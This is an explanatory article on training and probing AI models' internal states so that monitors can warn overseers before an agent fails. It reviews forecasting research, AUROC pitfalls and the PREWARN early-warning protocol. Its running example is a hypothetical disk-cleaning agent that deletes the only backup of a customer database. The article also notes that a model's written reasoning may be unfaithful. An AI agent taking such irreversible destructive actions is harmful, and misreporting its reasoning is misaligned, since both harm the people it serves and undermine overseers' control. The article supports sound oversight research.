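# Training AI models to have predictable internal states, so that overseers can anticipate what they will do

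## What would an overseer forecast, and from what?

Training AI models to have predictable internal states is a proposed technique for supervising AI systems. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, turns its input into an output by computing long lists of numbers at every step, which users never see. Developers would add a term to the network's training objective so that a second, usually smaller, model can forecast these numbers. A person or a program watching the system might then foresee a problem some steps ahead and stop it. Most of the training methods come from research with other aims, such as learning from unlabelled data or planning in games, and researchers have so far tested their use in oversight only piecemeal.

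### The agent as a loop

The technique matters most for AI agents, which take many actions to complete a task instead of answering once. At each step $t$, an agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as a camera frame or the output of a computer command. It combines this with what it retains from earlier steps to form an internal state $h_t$, which it uses to produce an action $a_t$. The action changes something in the world, and the change shows up in the next observation. For example, an agent told to free disk space on a company's server might list the folders, check their sizes, delete some old log files, look at the result and continue, until at step 40 it deletes the only backup of a customer database.

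The internal state, also called the hidden or latent state, is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one step and uses to produce its output. A large language model has one such vector, thousands of numbers long, for every token (a word or a piece of one) at every layer. In a recurrent network, the vector passes from each step to the next and serves as memory. Overseers have to choose which of these numbers to look at. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) count every intermediate computation behind an action as part of the agent's inner state. From these, they pick the most explored line of play for an agent that searches ahead, and a late layer of the network for an agent that doesn't search.

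A forecast also needs to define "step", which for a language-model agent can mean one token or one complete command. A forecast of the next ten tokens covers part of a sentence, while a forecast of the next ten commands may cover most of a job.

### Why a warning should come before the act

An overseer is the person or system that watches an agent and can stop or redirect it. A warning at step 35 gives the overseer time to pause the agent, question it, or withdraw its permission to delete. Learning at step 41 that the backup is gone helps little. Detection afterwards can still limit the damage and show developers what to fix, but if nobody can undo the act, it only allows an investigation to begin. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which argues that anticipation should be its own research field, gives the example of a robot that fails to deliver a parcel. In that case, whether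 engineers could have foreseen the failure matters more than whether they can explain it later.

Agents also now work for long stretches. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents' 50% time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs for it, at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), updated the measurements. According to a news summary of the report, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the length of task that leading models can complete keeps doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal also writes, citing the news outlet The Information, that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.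 The trend is more reliable than the exact hours. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human timings, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in those timings as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's unit is human working time, so it gives neither the number of steps an agent takes nor the minutes on the clock. It does indicate how much can happen before a finished result reaches anyone for review. And by definition, an agent at its 50% time horizon fails on half its attempts, so there are plenty of failures to foresee. (METR's term has nothing to do with the horizon of a forecast, which is the number of steps ahead that the forecast reaches.)

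### Probes and forecasters

The simplest tool for reading an internal state is a probe, a small classifier that looks for one property. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in $h_t$ by a weight, add up the products, and turn the sum into a probability. To build one, researchers record states from many runs, label each one (for example, by whether the user has approved deletions), and adjust the probe's weights until its probabilities fit the labels, leaving the agent's own network unchanged. Researchers keep probes simple because a large classifier might compute the property itself. If a weighted sum is enough to recover the property, the network has very likely computed it already.

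A forecaster predicts an agent's later states or behaviour from its present state, so a probe trained on labels from later steps is a forecaster. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) describes an early example from a system that played the team video game Dota 2. Small networks were trained to estimate how far off a given game event was from the system's recurrent memory. The researchers coded distance as a decaying sum, in which an event $k$ steps ahead adds $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, an event at the next step adds 0.99 and one a hundred steps away adds about 0.37, so a rising output means that the event is getting closer.

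A probe or forecaster becomes a monitor once it runs during operation with a threshold for raising an alarm. Researchers often grade monitors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Suppose that 100 recorded runs end in harm, 100 do not, and the monitor gives each run a score. Pairing every harmful run with every harmless one gives 10,000 pairs. AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the harmful run has the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common harm is, so it is useful for comparing monitors. However, a monitor with a high AUROC can still overwhelm an overseer with false alarms when harm is rare.

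### Four things to predict

One option is to forecast the model's next internal state, $h_{t+1}$, or a state several steps later. The training data need no separate labeling, because the correct answers are the states that occur later in each run, and nobody has to define harm in advance. However, an overseer can't interpret a predicted vector of several thousand numbers without a probe, so a state forecaster is only one part of an oversight system. For example, it could predict the state at step 45, and a probe for "about to delete something irreplaceable" could then be applied to that prediction.

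An overseer could also forecast the agent's next action or next several actions, and every run again supplies the correct answers. Chung and colleagues start from the situation $S_t$ that the agent faces and the action $A_t$ it has just chosen, and estimate the probability of each possible sequence of the next $L$ actions, where $L$ is the horizon. They set $L$ to five in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and gave credit only when all five predicted moves were right. This is a strict test, since a forecaster that gets each move right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 59% of the time. It also penalizes errors that may not matter, such as wrongly predicting the order in which an agent deletes two useless log files.

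Forecasting a later event avoids this. Somebody first defines the event as a yes-or-no test $g$ on situations and actions, and the forecaster estimates the chance that the test comes out positive at least once in the next $L$ steps:

$$P\big(g(S_{t+k}, A_{t+k}) = 1 \text{ for some } k \le L \mid S_t, A_t\big).$$

In the Sokoban experiments, the researchers painted a random empty square blue and asked whether the player would stand on it within five steps. For a self-driving car, the event might be running a red light within a minute. Such events are closer to what an overseer cares about, but the overseer has to name the event beforehand and collect examples of it. The model's state may also lack the information needed to predict the event. Chung and colleagues suspect that some of their agents ignored the blue square because it didn't affect reward. Success on one target also doesn't guarantee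 success on another. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a Sokoban agent whose states held a plan but no linear representation of "the action to take in $n$ steps".

The last candidate is whether a whole run will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues for predicting outcomes like this. Anticipating every step is impractical, and it may be undesirable, because people use AI partly to get results they could not have produced themselves. Its example is six imaginary self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads, another does badly in fog, and two follow no simple pattern. A passenger who knows the road and the weather can decide when to trust the first two, but could not do so from the average alone.

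Run-level forecasts have few labels to learn from. A thousand runs of 200 steps give nearly 200,000 pairs of successive states, but only a thousand outcomes. Failure is also an imperfect proxy for harm, because an agent can complete its task and still do damage. The disk-cleaning agent that deletes the backup, for example, does free a lot of disk space.

### With or without the action

A forecast of the next state can be conditional or unconditional, and the choice decides much of what an overseer can learn from it. A conditional forecast takes the agent's action as given and estimates $P(h_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$. An unconditional forecast has only the present state to go on, so it has to cover the agent's choice as well:

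$$P(h_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid h_t)\, P(h_{t+1} \mid h_t, a).$$

Suppose the agent on the server is equally likely to move the backup folder or to delete it. If a forecaster is told which the agent chose, it may predict the next state almost perfectly. Otherwise, two very different states are possible. If the forecaster must then give a single answer and training penalises squared error, its best answer is the average of the two states, which matches neither.

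A standard identity from statistics separates the two sources of uncertainty. For each number in the state,

$$\mathrm{Var}(h_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(h_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[h_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t]\big),$$

where the outer average and variance run over the actions the agent might take from $h_t$. The first term on the right is what remains unknown once the action is known, chiefly how the world will respond. The second is the spread that comes from the agent's own choice. An objective that supplies the action can shrink the first term to nothing and leave the second as large as before, and the decision to delete sits in the second. Language models are the extreme case. The text so far and the next token together fix the next hidden state completely, so a conditional forecast can come close to perfection however hard the token itself is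 to guess.

When an agent always takes its most probable action, as Chung and colleagues' agents did in tests, its full state determines its next action but not later ones, which also depend on observations that have not yet arrived.

Conditional forecasts are directly useful where a checkpoint stands between proposing an action and carrying it out, because the overseer can already see the command and wants to know what would follow. An overseer can also turn conditional forecasts into unconditional ones by simulation, repeatedly drawing an action from the agent's policy (the rule that gives each action its probability) and forecasting the result. Chung and colleagues point out that the policy alone is not enough for this, because the situations the agent will face are unknown. The simulation also needs a model of the world, and if that model is poor, the simulated agent runs into situations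 unlike any in its training and may behave differently from the real one. Most oversight, then, needs unconditional forecasts, and low error on the conditional task is weak evidence that those forecasts will be accurate.

### The chain of claims

For training of this kind to prevent harm, four claims have to hold together:

1. The objective makes internal states predictable, including on the tasks the agent meets in use.
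2. Predictable states make behaviour predictable, above all the behaviour an overseer would want to stop.
3. The forecast comes early enough to leave time for a response.
4. Someone can act on it, whether a person or an automatic rule with the power to pause the agent.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. A network whose states never change is perfectly predictable, but its states carry no information about what it will do. A forecaster may correctly predict a deletion only once the command is half written. An alarm may come in time but reach someone who can't stop the agent, or who has seen so many false alarms that they ignore it. Chung and colleagues raise a related worry that a false forecast could lead someone to shut down an agent that wasn't going to do anything wrong. Most experiments test one claim in the chain, so a good result for the training objective is little evidence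 that overseers could save the backup unless other evidence supports the claims in between.

### Two rival approaches

Most work on reading internal states studies models that have already been trained. Chung and colleagues, for instance, build forecasters for a trained and fixed policy, and leave the development of agents "both predictable and high-performing" to future research. Reading a finished model doesn't reduce its capability, and an outside auditor with access to the internal states can do it even if the developer didn't plan for it. However, the auditor can use only the information that ordinary training happened to put in those states. Training for predictability tries to make the states more informative, but it needs the developer's cooperation from the start, may reduce capability, and applies training pressure to the same states that the forecaster will later depend on.

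Overseers of language models can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. This needs no probe or labelled states, and a sentence such as "the backup folder is the largest, so I will remove it" gives warning in terms that anyone can follow. But the text is an output of the model's computation and may not describe it faithfully. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that language models can imitate human-sounding explanations without giving the real ones. Internal states are harder to interpret, but the network uses them to produce its next action. An overseer can use both written reasoning and a probe on a model that was not trained for predictability, so such training should be judged by how much warning it adds to what those two already provide.

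## What do the internal states of ordinary models already reveal about what comes next?

An overseer can already predict part of what an AI agent will do from the internal states that ordinary training produces. These predictions are best for agents that make an explicit plan before acting. The hidden states of language models also carry a good deal of information about the coming answer, but most of what researchers have extracted early in a run seems to concern the task rather than that particular run. An overseer needs information about the run itself to decide whether to stop it.

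### Four agents in a puzzle game

Chung and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They trained four kinds of agent for 25 million moves each and tested how much a forecaster improves when it sees an agent's internal state as well as the board.

| Agent | How it chooses a move | What the forecaster received |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches through possible moves in a learned model of the game, by a fixed procedure | The line of play that the search explored most |
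| Thinker | Uses a learned model of the game too, but also learns how to search in it | Every line of play it tried, with a summary of the search |
| DRC | Has no game model to search in; a recurrent network runs several rounds of computation per move | The hidden state after each round |
| IMPALA | Has no game model and shows no sign of planning | The last layer of its image-processing stage |

DRC plays better when it gets more rounds of computation, which suggests that it plans somewhere in its hidden state.

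The researchers recorded 50,000 moves from each trained agent to train the forecasters and another 10,000 to test them. Every forecaster received the current board and the move the agent had just chosen, and the baseline received nothing else. The baseline forecaster for MuZero predicted all five of the next moves correctly 40% of the time, and adding MuZero's plan as an input raised this to 87%. Thinker's plans improved accuracy by a similar amount, while the hidden states of DRC and IMPALA improved it only moderately.

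A plan helps so much because it is already a list of moves, which is what the forecaster has to produce. It can still be wrong, partly because MuZero searches again before every move and may choose a different line. To use a hidden state, a forecaster first has to learn how the network encodes its plans, if it has any. Chung and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may have produced moderate gains because they contain a plan, or just because they describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. Easier learning probably explains at least some of the gains, since IMPALA's forecaster improved too. Later work suggests that DRC's hidden state does contain a plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) recounts how researchers used linear probes to find one that causally affects the agent's moves. The paper's own analysis needs no probe, because individual channels of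 the hidden state hold the plan. If the DRC agent in the forecasting study also had such a plan, 50,000 examples were probably too few for the forecaster to recover all of it.

When the task was to forecast whether the player would step on the blue square within five moves, plans from MuZero and Thinker helped, but hidden states from DRC and IMPALA didn't. DRC and IMPALA may have ignored the square because it didn't affect reward, and an additional test supports this. When the forecaster received all the blocks of IMPALA's image-processing stage instead of only the last one, its forecasts improved slightly, probably because the earlier blocks still carried the square's position. For MuZero and Thinker, the researchers had added a training objective that made the agents' game models reproduce the whole board, including details that didn't affect reward, and this didn't make the agents play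 any worse. The added objective was probably part of the reason their plans helped forecast this event, which is mildly encouraging for the idea of shaping internal states on purpose.

An overseer can also simulate the agent instead of reading its internal state. For DRC and IMPALA, Chung and colleagues ran the agent for five steps in a learned model of the game and gave the forecaster the result. This worked even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, both for predicting moves and for the blue square. The learned model was nearly perfect and the agents always took their most probable move, so the simulation came close to matching what the agents then did.

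In three separate tests, the researchers then made the game harder to model by shrinking the game model, cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves at random, or displaying the player slightly away from its true position. Forecasts of moves generally lost more accuracy when based on simulation than when based on plans. In the shrunken model, for example, the simulated player pushed a box through a wall, which the real game doesn't allow. A plan made with a bad model, by contrast, is still the plan the agent is about to follow. For forecasts about the blue square, neither method was consistently more robust, since a poor model often got the square itself wrong.

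These results come from one small puzzle game, Sokoban. A company's server, with its users and internet connections, is much harder to simulate, which makes internal states more attractive for predicting what a model will do there. But today's language models have no search tree that an overseer can copy out, so in this respect they are closer to DRC than to MuZero.

### Forecasts from one state of a language model

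A single hidden state in a language model contains some information about tokens beyond the next one. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took a hidden state from GPT-J-6B, an early open model with 28 layers, at the end of a text such as "Madison Square Garden is located in". They inserted it into the model while it processed an unrelated prompt. If the model then continued with "New York City", the inserted state must have contained that information. With a prompt optimised for the purpose, they recovered later tokens from the middle layers with about 48% accuracy, compared with 20% for a baseline that used only the preceding token.

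These forecasts were conditional on the correct tokens in between, which the method supplied. Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy for the token after next was 95% where the model's confidence in the next token was at least 90%, but 26% where it was below 30%. A state like this is therefore most useful where the text is already easy to predict.

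Overseers usually care more about what kind of answer is coming than about its exact words. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, tried to predict the kind of answer before the model had produced any of it. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on many prompts, recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt (from layer 18 of 32), and trained linear probes to predict a property of the finished answer, such as whether the model would refuse. They used separate data to look for a confidence threshold above which at least 90% of a probe's predictions were right, and had the probe abstain below it.

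How often the probe was confident enough to predict depended heavily on the behaviour:

- On a set of harmful and harmless requests, it predicted whether the model would comply in 83% of cases.
- On two sets that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, it predicted whether the model would decline to answer in 44% and 15% of cases.
- For errors in a required data format, it made predictions in just over 8% of cases on two of three datasets, and none on the third.
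- For answers in which the model would have low confidence, it made predictions in around 4% of cases.

When the probe did predict whether the model would refuse, it was right more than 90% of the time. According to the conference abstract of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, a warning system built on such probes reduced jailbreaking (using a prompt to get a model to ignore its safety training) by 91%.

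The same method can predict the conclusion of a chain of reasoning before the reasoning starts. On 27 text-classification datasets, Ashok and May skipped the reasoning whenever the probe was confident. This cut computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* applies a related technique to two far larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Its probes predict a model's final multiple-choice answer at any point during its reasoning.

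Ashok and May's probes did somewhat worse on prompts that led to long outputs, which is a bad sign for agents. They were also little better than chance at predicting whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong. Ashok and May's explanation is that a linear probe can't detect an error that the model has no information about. However, *No Answer Needed* reports that probes trained on general trivia questions did predict correctness from the question alone, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The kind of question may account for the difference, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

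Forecasts from the prompt come as early as any forecast can, but they can't distinguish between attempts at the same prompt. The model's state at the last prompt token is the same each time, so the probe's score is too. The overseer of the disk-cleaning agent could learn from such a probe that the instruction is risky, but not which one attempt in ten will end with a deleted backup. The probe may not even be measuring anything about the agent, since a probe that only recognised harmful requests would also be good at predicting refusals.

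### Predicting failure during a run

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict, during an agent's attempt at a task, whether the attempt would fail. Three small open models each made 800 attempts in each of two text environments. In TextCraft, the agent has to craft an item by following a multi-step recipe, and in WebShop, it has to find and buy a product that fits a request. After each of the first six rounds (one action and the environment's response), a separate linear probe estimated the chance of failure from the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action.

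On TextCraft, the probes were accurate after one round, with an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. The signal took longer to appear on WebShop. For Qwen3-1.7B, AUROC rose from 0.591 after the first round to 0.896 after the third and above 0.92 later. For Llama-3.2-3B, it stayed near chance until after the second round. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, early probes reached 0.815 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.764 for Qwen3-1.7B.

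The researchers used the scores to stop attempts that looked likely to fail, with thresholds set so that 90% of successful attempts would pass all six checks. This saved between 25% and 60% of the generated tokens, depending on the model and environment. They also built a version that used only signs visible from outside the model: how probable the agent's own tokens were, how much it wrote, how long the history was, and how many error messages it received. In the first round, that version did barely better than chance. With thresholds set to keep 95% of successes, it saved 9.9% of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, compared with 41.6% for the probe, and combining the two brought no further gain.

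So the hidden states held information that those outward signs lacked. This doesn't show that they held more than a careful reader could get from the text. Ruan and colleagues deliberately chose features that are easy to compute, and they ran Qwen3-1.7B with its written reasoning switched off, so they didn't compare probes with the main alternative, reading that reasoning.

### A hard task or a failing run?

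A more serious problem with reading these scores as forecasts about a run is that a probe can score well by detecting how hard the task is, without detecting anything about how the present attempt is going. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two real bug reports from the software project Django. An agent attempted each of them ten times, fixing one nine times and the other only once. A predictor that ignored the attempts entirely could give every attempt at the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard one 0.9.

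The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 of them, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair, the order is reversed. The remaining 18 pairs each consist of two attempts at the same task, which have equal scores, so each pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although the predictor has no information about which attempts at a given task will fail.

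To separate the two abilities, the researchers split the pairs. If $w$ is the share of pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task by the same model, then

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

$A_{\text{within}}$, the within-task AUROC, measures how well a predictor tells failing runs from successful runs of the same task. Any score based on the task alone gets exactly 0.5. In the Django example $w$ is 18%, but $w$ shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. It was below 0.07% in all the main collections of runs in the study, so the usual pooled AUROC contains almost no information about within-task accuracy.

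Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same confusion in mathematical reasoning. Bulut closely reconstructed a published experiment in which a probe reads the hidden state after only four tokens of a solution and predicts whether the solution will be correct. Because the data included 256 solutions to each problem by a single model, Bulut could test the same probe among solutions to the same problem, for the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. The table shows this result beside those of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues for about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama 3 models.

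| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: failure rate of the task, current run ignored | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Coding: behaviour over the first 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Coding: behaviour over the first 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Coding: behaviour over the first 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Coding: behaviour over the first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Mathematics: hidden state after 4 tokens | 0.849 | 0.496 |

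The coding rows in this table use outward behaviour. To test hidden states, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues needed repeated attempts by open models. They found these in the data behind *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), which trains probes on an agent's hidden state to predict properties of the program the agent will have written several steps later. The data include ten attempts by each of two models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, at 500 software tasks. Their linear probes after one, three, five and ten turns had an average within-task AUROC of 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. The best Qwen probe reached 0.551.

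A faulty method probably doesn't explain such low scores. When the researchers planted the outcome in the data as a check, the probe found it every time. The same hidden states also revealed which software project the agent was working on, in some cases perfectly. For Laguna, the data rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but not a weaker signal.

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan and colleagues always tested a probe on tasks that it had not met in training, which stops it from memorising tasks but not from learning general signs of difficulty, such as a long recipe. With 100 TextCraft tasks and eight attempts at each, pairs of attempts at the same task make up at most 1% of the pairs behind the first-round figures. A probe could therefore reach an AUROC of 0.86 without being able to tell which attempts at the same task would fail. It might also be able to tell quite well,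 because the models were small and failures seem to be easier to predict in weak agents. Among 17 models on another benchmark, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured a within-task AUROC of 0.832 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Those figures are rough, as they rest on only about 1,000 same-task pairs, but Llama 3 showed the same tendency after ten turns, with 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter version and 0.569 for the 405-billion one. If this holds generally, results from small models will make monitoring look easier than it is for the stronger agents that most need it.

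Knowing that a task is hard is still useful. In a replay of recorded runs with a budget of two million tokens, choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success and token use solved 162 of them, compared with 53 for taking tasks in turn. An overseer could similarly use difficulty to decide which runs to watch closely. Adding a real monitor to stop runs early brought no further benefit, and simulated monitors began to help only at a within-task AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93. That threshold applies when the aim is to save computation, where stopping a good run does about as much harm as letting a bad one continue. A much weaker monitor might be worth having if it could prevent something like the deletion of a customer database. However, all these studies test predictions of task failure, and none tests whether harmful acts are any easier to foresee.

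### Why the early signal is weak

Early in a run, there may often be little for a probe to find because the outcome is still open. In another experiment, which supports this, Bulut stopped two small models partway through mathematics problems and had them continue several times from the same point. In 148 cases, some of the first four attempts succeeded and others failed. After eight attempts, 55 of those cases had three to five successes. All the continuations from one point start from the same hidden state, so no probe that reads the state there could tell which of them will succeed. The token limit on each continuation may have contributed to the mixed results, but no forecaster can foresee what depends on later random choices or new observations. If outcomes are often still open early in a run, that would also explain why within-task accuracy rises as the run goes on.

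When Bulut fitted a separate probe to each of the 22 problems, however, the probes could detect failures from the first tokens on three of them, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.92. On two of these three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without working the problem through. A probe can detect an early choice of that kind. If an agent decides at step 5 to delete the largest folder, a probe might likewise predict the deletion, unless the agent later changes course.

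Alternatively, the information may be present but hard to extract. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Its Behavior Forecaster reads one complete run of a reasoning model, including the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts how often the model would give the same answer if it ran again. For training data, the researchers ran the model ten times on each prompt and counted how often the answers agreed. A second version of the forecaster predicts how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt.

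The forecaster starts as a copy of the model whose behaviour it predicts, and training adjusts the whole copy. Levy and colleagues scored it by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put all cases in the right order and 0 if they are unrelated to it. For reruns of Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster scored 0.740. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, given the same text but no special training, scored 0.224 and 0.267. So the text of a run can contain usable information that a capable model misses. The skill doesn't carry over well to new material, though. A forecaster for another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, scored only 0.005 on logic puzzles absent from its training, and 0.438 after some further training on them.

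The variants that Levy and colleagues tried with OLMo bear most directly on training for predictability. For reruns, the full forecaster scored 0.568 and one that saw only the prompt scored 0.348, so seeing the particular run helped. When the researchers left the copied model unchanged and trained only a small network on its hidden states, the score was 0.475, about the same as the 0.477 for a network of the same design that started from random weights. For dependence on parts of the prompt, reading the unchanged hidden states gave 0.245, compared with 0.723 for the full forecaster. A substantial amount of the predictive information in ordinary hidden states is therefore in a form that a small network can't easily use.

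A training objective that made this information easy to extract could improve monitors that use little compute, without changing what the agent does. It would not help predict outcomes that are not yet determined. To make those predictable, training would also have to change the agent's behaviour, so that it commits to a course of action earlier or varies less between attempts.

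## When does a forecast count as an early warning?

A forecast counts as an early warning if it triggers an alarm long enough before the failure begins for a person or an automated system to act. The monitor also has to raise few false alarms. AUROC measures neither the timing of alarms nor the number of false ones. When researchers measured both for one kind of language-model failure, probes with nearly perfect AUROC warned early of most failures in two models but only a minority in a third.

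### Onset, lead time and three tasks

An onset is the first step at which a failure or harmful act is under way, and lead time is the number of steps between an alarm and the next onset. Evaluators have to choose which step counts as the onset. For the disk-cleaning agent, it could be when the server deletes the backup or, earlier, when the agent starts writing the command. Choosing the earlier step shortens every lead time, even though the agent and the monitor are the same.

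De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, separate three tasks that a monitor of a language model can perform:

- It can classify a finished response as containing a failure or not.
- It can detect, at a given token, that a failure is already under way.
- It can warn that a failure is about to begin, for example within the next 256 tokens.

Success at the first two tasks is weak evidence of success at the third. Suppose a monitor's score stays near zero until the backup is gone, then jumps to one. Ranking runs by their highest score would put every harmful run above every harmless one. The AUROC would be 1, even though every alarm came too late to save the backup.

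De Negri and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, but 0.62 over those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, no better than guessing, over predictions made before clinicians had ordered the first test or treatment. The model's predictions may have depended partly on the clinicians' suspicions.

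Published lead times are hard to compare because evaluations define "early" differently. According to De Negri and colleagues, some measure lead time back from the end of the run, which may come long after the harm began. Another evaluation counts an alarm as timely if it comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence.

### The PREWARN protocol

De Negri and colleagues propose an evaluation protocol called PREWARN, which works for any failure whose onset someone has marked. It has three steps:

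1. Choose a false-alarm budget $\beta$, the largest acceptable share of healthy responses (those without the failure) that raise an alarm. Then find the lowest threshold that stays within this budget on a validation set of recorded responses.
2. Keep that threshold fixed and run the monitor on a separate test set, noting every token at which its score reaches the threshold.
3. Compare the position of these alarms with the marked onsets.

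A response triggers an alarm if its highest score reaches the threshold. The first step is to pick the lowest threshold $\tau$ for which $A(\tau) \le \beta$, where $A(\tau)$ is the share of healthy validation responses that trigger an alarm and $\beta$ is the false-alarm budget. With 2,000 healthy responses and a budget of 5%, at most 100 of them may trigger an alarm. Where a missed failure does more harm than a false alarm, developers can set a limit on misses instead.

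The budget applies to whole responses because small error rates per step add up. If a monitor had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, about 87% of healthy 200-step runs would contain at least one ($1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$).

Two of PREWARN's measures concern early warning most directly. The early-warning rate is the share of failures, among those with an alarm, where the first alarm comes before the onset. Warning coverage is the share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that the monitor flags. Alarms at random positions will sometimes precede the onset, so the protocol also computes the early-warning rate for random alarms with the same budget.

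### Repetition loops in three open models

De Negri and colleagues tested the protocol on looping, a failure with a clear beginning in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. They sampled Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, collecting ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked its labels in the test sets. The onset was the first token of the passage that the model later repeated, so no repetition was visible at that point. In the main test sets, 3% to 9% of responses ended in a loop.

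The researchers trained linear probes to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset. The selected probe for each model had an AUROC above 0.99. A rule that cannot provide early warning, because it flags only the last token of a response that has hit the length limit, also had an AUROC above 0.99.

On Apertus, AUROC stayed above 0.96 for probes at every layer, but warning coverage was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. In another test, erasing all but the highest score in each response left AUROC unchanged. The first alarm then preceded the onset in at most 2% of loops, because the highest score usually comes deep inside the loop.

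The table shows how early the selected probes raised their first alarm under two false-alarm budgets. The percentages cover only loops on which a probe raised an alarm. These made up at least 97% of all loops, except for Mistral at the 1% budget (89%).

| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm before onset, 5% budget | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Same, for random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
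| Median first alarm, 5% budget | 172 tokens before onset | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |
| First alarm before onset, 1% budget | 43% | 18% | 8% |
| Median first alarm, 1% budget | 38 tokens after onset | 250 tokens after | 300 tokens after |

At the 5% budget, the probes on Apertus and Llama gave early warning, while the probe on Mistral mostly detected loops that had already started. At the 1% budget, the median first alarm came too late on all three models.

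The hidden states of Apertus and Llama contained information that simpler signals lacked. De Negri and colleagues tried six rules based on response length, repetition or the model's confidence in its tokens, and none warned much more often than random alarms. Some of the probes' success may still come from detecting length, because on these two models loops usually began at a point where healthy responses had already ended, and the probes flagged healthy responses more often the longer they ran.

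The researchers also trained "adapted" probes, in which small trainable additions to a copy of the model change the hidden states that the probe reads. At the same layer as before, these probes flagged 52% of the last 256 tokens before the onset on Apertus, up from 19%, and 49% on Llama, up from 9%. The early-warning rate rose much less, to 70% on Apertus and 66% on Llama, because many of the new flags fell in responses that already had an early alarm. When each kind of probe read the layer selected for it, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the onset on Apertus and Llama, but still after the onset on Mistral. De Negri and colleagues point out that adaptation can make information easier to read but can't add information that is missing from the response so far. The signal on Mistral may therefore be weak or absent until the loop begins.

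Early warning also transferred poorly to new kinds of prompts. On programming and medical questions that the training data didn't cover, the ordinary probes' early-warning rate fell to 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. Their false-alarm rates also fell, to below 1%, so the old threshold was effectively stricter on these questions. The adapted probes held up better on Apertus, where they warned before almost all of the 24 loops.

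### How many alarms are right?

A false-alarm rate of 5% can still mean that most alarms are false, because failures are rare. Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 runs, of which 2% fail. The monitor warns early on 80% of the failing runs and raises a false alarm on 5% of the healthy ones. This gives 160 early warnings (80% of 200) and 490 false alarms (5% of 9,800), so only about a quarter of these 650 alarms are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of runs that fail, $s$ the share of failures with an early warning and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

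$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

(This leaves out alarms that come after the onset.)

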